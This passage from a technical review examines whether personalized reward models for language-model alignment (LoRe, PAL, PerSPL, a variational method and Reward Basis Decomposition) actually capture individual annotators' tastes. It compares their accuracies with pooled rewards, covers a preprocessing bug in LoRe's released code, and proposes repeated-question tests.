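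People's judgments shaped those reward models, but each model averages over many people. Barreto and colleagues conjecture that the advantage would be larger with real individuals, because averaging has removed some of the differences between them. They also dropped every pair on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, which makes sense for a test of adaptation but means the results don't measure how often people disagree on ordinary pairs.

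### Personal rewards fitted to real people

The next table shows the results for human annotators. Each cell gives the percent accuracy for existing annotators, then for new ones. PAL is the prototype method of Chen and colleagues. For the summaries, each existing annotator contributed 100 comparisons.

| Data | Experiment by | Pretrained model | Pooled reward | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
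| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 58.8 / 57.3 | 64.0 / 61.0 | 70.8 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 |
| PRISM | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 54.7 / 54.9 | 60.0 / 60.2 | 60.8 / 60.8 | 60.4 / 59.7 |
| Summaries | Bose and colleagues | 56.3 / 57.3 | 60.0 / 60.0 | 64.1 / 64.9 | 65.0 / 66.2 |
| Summaries | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 51.9 / 51.8 | 59.9 / 59.0 | 60.4 / 59.1 | 61.6 / 61.0 |
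| Summaries | Xu and colleagues | 64.5 / 64.6 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 56.9 / 56.4 | 65.3 / 68.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Xu and colleagues | 80.3 / 76.9 | 80.3 / 78.1 | 58.4 / 58.4 | 81.3 / 78.4 |

LoRe reports 71.0% accuracy for new annotators on PRISM, ten points above the pooled reward. This would be the best evidence for shared directions among real people, but it is hard to believe because new annotators supplied only about four comparisons each. Even if the shared directions were known exactly, estimating $r$ weights from four comparisons would leave a squared error of about $r$ in the reward gaps, which is as large as the signal when $r = 1$.

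Eldagla and colleagues found two errors in the code released with LoRe. First, the code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward could then distinguish the two responses by their punctuation. Second, the code took its reference direction from an internal layer of the pretrained model instead of the scoring layer. After they corrected the procedure, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the accuracy of the pretrained model.

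They cite private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, according to which the preprocessing error affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect is less clear, because the 98% doesn't match the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues published for PRISM, and a formatting clue should have helped the pooled reward as much as LoRe. The lower PRISM figures in the table's second row come from a different language model, so they aren't a strict replication. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the 71.0%.

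The results for summaries are more consistent, with LoRe beating the pooled reward in all three experiments by 1.7 to 6.2 points. But the pooled reward is a poor baseline, which a method would also beat just by overfitting less. With 20 annotators and 100 comparisons each, it has 4,096 features but only 2,000 answers, so it can fit every answer perfectly and learn mostly noise. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it did worse than the pretrained model it started from.

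Xu and colleagues also trained a reward of the same form as LoRe's on the same labeled comparisons, but used their own training procedure. Their reward predicted 69.5% of existing annotators' choices, compared with 65.3% for LoRe. This 4.2-point difference comes from the training procedure, not from personal rewards, and is twice LoRe's lead over pooling in that experiment.

Xu and colleagues' full method, PerSPL, adds a large pool of responses that nobody has compared. It predicts from each user's answers which of these the user would like, and trains on the confident predictions. It had the highest average accuracy in every main comparison, including 83.0% and 81.0% on Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues did not train a pooled reward on the same extra responses, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the responses from the benefit of the personal weights. With 571 test comparisons,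 an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so LoRe's lead of at most one point over pooling on Chatbot Arena may well be due to chance.

### A gain that may not be personal

The variational method scored highest in its own experiments with people, with 62.1% and 61.6% on PRISM, about 1.7 points above pooling. It describes each user by a probability distribution over tastes, which narrows as the user answers more questions. The user's weights depend on how close this distribution is to several learned distributions, each corresponding to one basic reward.

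The method also becomes more cautious when the basic rewards conflict. Let $\mu$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of their reward gaps, using the user's weights. The predicted probability is then

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\Big).$$

If two equally weighted basic rewards give gaps of 3 and −1, then $\mu = 1$ and $v = 4$. The method predicts a 65% chance that the first response wins, instead of the 73% that $\mu$ alone would give.

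This caution seems to account for much of the gain. When the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss replaced the cautious one, average accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the pooled reward's 60.1%. The advantage over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when the new user had made only one comparison. A model can learn hardly anything about a person from one comparison, so a better shared reward or less overfitting explains this advantage more easily than knowledge of individual tastes.

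Data from people who answered thousands of questions provide some evidence of lasting differences between annotators. For the five most active workers in the summary data, Park and colleagues' two clusters predicted choices better than a pooled reward did. This result supports the second claim but not the third.

The evidence from real people also includes the volunteers who preferred Shenfeld and colleagues' personalized responses to GPT-4o's. But their choices measure the whole system, and responses selected with a good shared reward might also have beaten GPT-4o's.

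### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to separate the two contributions. It writes each annotator's parameter as

$$\theta_m = U(\bar\alpha + \delta_m),$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is common to everyone and $\delta_m$ is annotator $m$'s deviation. The method fits both parts together, with a separate penalty on the size of each. Setting every $\delta_m$ to zero afterwards leaves a single shared reward, which can be scored on the same held-out pairs.

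On Community Alignment, the pretrained reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. The full method's accuracy was 3.0 points higher (standard deviation 0.4 across ranks 1 to 20 and five random seeds). Removing the personal part lowered accuracy by 0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19), so the whole gain over the pretrained model came from the shared reward.

Comparing each annotator's reward with other people's led to the same conclusion. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, the reward direction fitted to an annotator predicted that annotator's choices about as well as one fitted to another annotator chosen at random.

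Eldagla and colleagues varied the penalty's strength from 16 down to zero and found no reliable benefit from the personal parts at any value, so excessive shrinkage probably does not explain why they failed to help. Without the penalty, the personal part changed accuracy by −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

This last number is surprisingly good for a model fitting pure noise. If the sweep used eight directions, as the method's tuning did, estimating eight weights freely from 135 answers should add a squared error of about 0.24 to each person's reward gaps. In a population without personal differences, that would lower accuracy by roughly two points. Perhaps training stopped before the personal parts of the model had grown, or perhaps people did differ, by about enough that the benefit of modeling their differences canceled the effect of the noise.

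Eldagla and colleagues also checked users with more data, and personal terms helped neither the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons nor the 37 with at least 250. This check has little power, though, since a user with 250 comparisons has only about 15 more training answers than the median user.

The test can detect very little at rank 1, where everyone's reward is a multiple of the same direction. A personal term then changes predictions only if it reverses the sign of someone's entire reward, which happened in 13 of 1,000 cases. More generally, accuracy ignores the size of a reward gap, so annotators might differ in how strongly they feel or how consistently they answer without affecting these results. Those differences would still matter for a welfare criterion that adds up people's rewards.

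#### New annotators

To test their method on new annotators, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared reward to 140 people, froze it, and then estimated a personal deviation for each of 60 others. The shared reward alone predicted 66.6% of the new annotators' choices, 2.9 points more than the pretrained model, so it worked as well for them as for the people it was fitted to.

| Newcomer's comparisons | Accuracy after adaptation | Change from the shared reward |
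|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The theory for newcomers predicts this unless tastes vary a great deal. With eight known directions and 50 answers, personal weights have a squared error of about 0.64, so adaptation helps only if the variance of annotators' reward gaps around the shared ones is larger than that. With five answers, the variance must exceed 6.4.

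#### What the shared reward learned

On a separate split, the shared reward predicted held-out choices more accurately than the pretrained model, so it isn't just a copy of that model. It was right 70.5% of the time on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model, and 63.3% on PRISM, compared with 59.0%. Length doesn't explain the result, since choosing the response with more words was right only 50.8% of the time.

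Eldagla and colleagues also divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared reward to each. The cosine between the two parameter vectors was only 0.37, but the two rewards' scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and each reward predicted the other half's choices almost as well as the reward fitted to that half. The parameters differed mostly in directions that hardly affect the predictions.

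A shared reward fitted to PRISM did not transfer well to Community Alignment, where it predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model. Shared directions learned from one collection of prompts and people may therefore be a poor starting point for annotators who answer different questions.

### How strong the planted signals were

Eldagla and colleagues used the 60 simulated users described earlier, with 240 comparisons each, to check that their method could find personal tastes. On one split, a single reward for everybody predicted 52.2% of held-out choices, while the users' own rewards predicted 91.1%. Replacing a user's own reward with someone else's lowered accuracy by 33 points on that split and by 40 on average over four splits. The method did less well at identifying individuals, as about half of the fitted rewards were closer to another user's true reward than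 to the right user's.

They then planted a signal in PRISM itself. They chose a direction in feature space, removed any existing preference along it, and divided the annotators into two groups with opposite tastes. For each pair, they shifted the feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses along this direction, towards the group's taste. With about 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 53.9% without the signal to 82.7% with it. Personal rewards reached 87.7%, while a single reward for everybody reached 57.3%.

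These controls rule out a broken method, but the planted signal was very large: the shift was half as long as the typical feature difference. If differences were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, a typical one would have a component 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so the planted component would be 32 times the usual size. Real features are uneven, and the ratio would be smaller along a direction in which they vary a lot. Every pair also contained the signal at full strength, so anyone who knew the direction could have identified a person's group from one answer.

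Recovery of the planted direction was still incomplete when Eldagla and colleagues made the signal eight times stronger. Accuracy stayed near 83%, although the planted direction should predict every choice. The researchers acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker preferences or preferences that the features encode differently.

### Why the personal terms added nothing

Perhaps people don't differ much in lasting ways after accounting for a good shared reward. The low-rank assumption would then hold trivially, with $r = 1$, and joint estimation would have no advantage over pooling. The clusters among the five summary workers are evidence against this as a general explanation, but people judging summaries under common instructions may differ from people chatting about topics they chose themselves.

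The small number of comparisons is a serious problem on PRISM, where 15 answers per person could reveal only very large differences, but it is less serious on Community Alignment. If the effective dimension of the features is a few hundred, 135 answers from each of 200 people should be enough to find a direction that contributes 0.1 or 0.2 to the mean squared reward gap. However, knowing such differences exactly would add only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and estimation error would reduce that gain. The result makes large differences along a few directions unlikely, but small ones are still possible.

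The features may also fail to capture what people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues used the last layer of a reward model trained to produce one score for everybody. Such training favors features that predict the typical annotator's choice and does nothing to preserve the others. This is consistent with the earlier simulation by Barreto and colleagues, in which adapting to new annotators helped only when the features had been learned using annotators' identities.

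The planted controls can't test this explanation because they include only tastes that are directions in the features the method uses. The experiments in the variational paper trained the features as well, and the gain on PRISM was still small. But four to six conversations per person may be too few to learn new features for personal tastes.

Finally, the pairs may leave little to disagree about, because people with very different values will choose the same response if it is clearly better written or more accurate. The users in the simulated control disagreed often, and Barreto and colleagues kept only contested pairs. In PRISM, people judged answers in their own conversations, so the data contain little direct information on how others would have judged the same pairs. If most pairs are uncontested, a reward fitted to them will seem to fit everyone, but it could still fail on the contested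 questions, where personal rewards would matter most.

Asking some questions twice, and giving some to several people, would help distinguish between these explanations. When choices are close to coin flips and reward gaps have variance $v$ across people, people agree with themselves more often than with each other by $v/8$. For $v = 0.4$ the difference is 5 percentage points, and detecting it at two standard errors takes about 750 repeated questions and 750 shared ones. For $v = 0.1$, it takes about 12,000 of each. These numbers don't depend on $d$ or on the quality of the features. The repeats should be far enough apart in time that people have forgotten their first answers.

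The rate at which people repeat their answers also gives a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. Predictions based on everyone's true choice probabilities would be right at least as often as people repeat themselves, since the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ is never below $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If people repeated 80% of their answers and a shared reward predicted 67%, accounting for personal tastes or using better features could raise accuracy by at least 13 points. If people repeated only 60%, a shared reward with 67% accuracy might already be close to the best possible.
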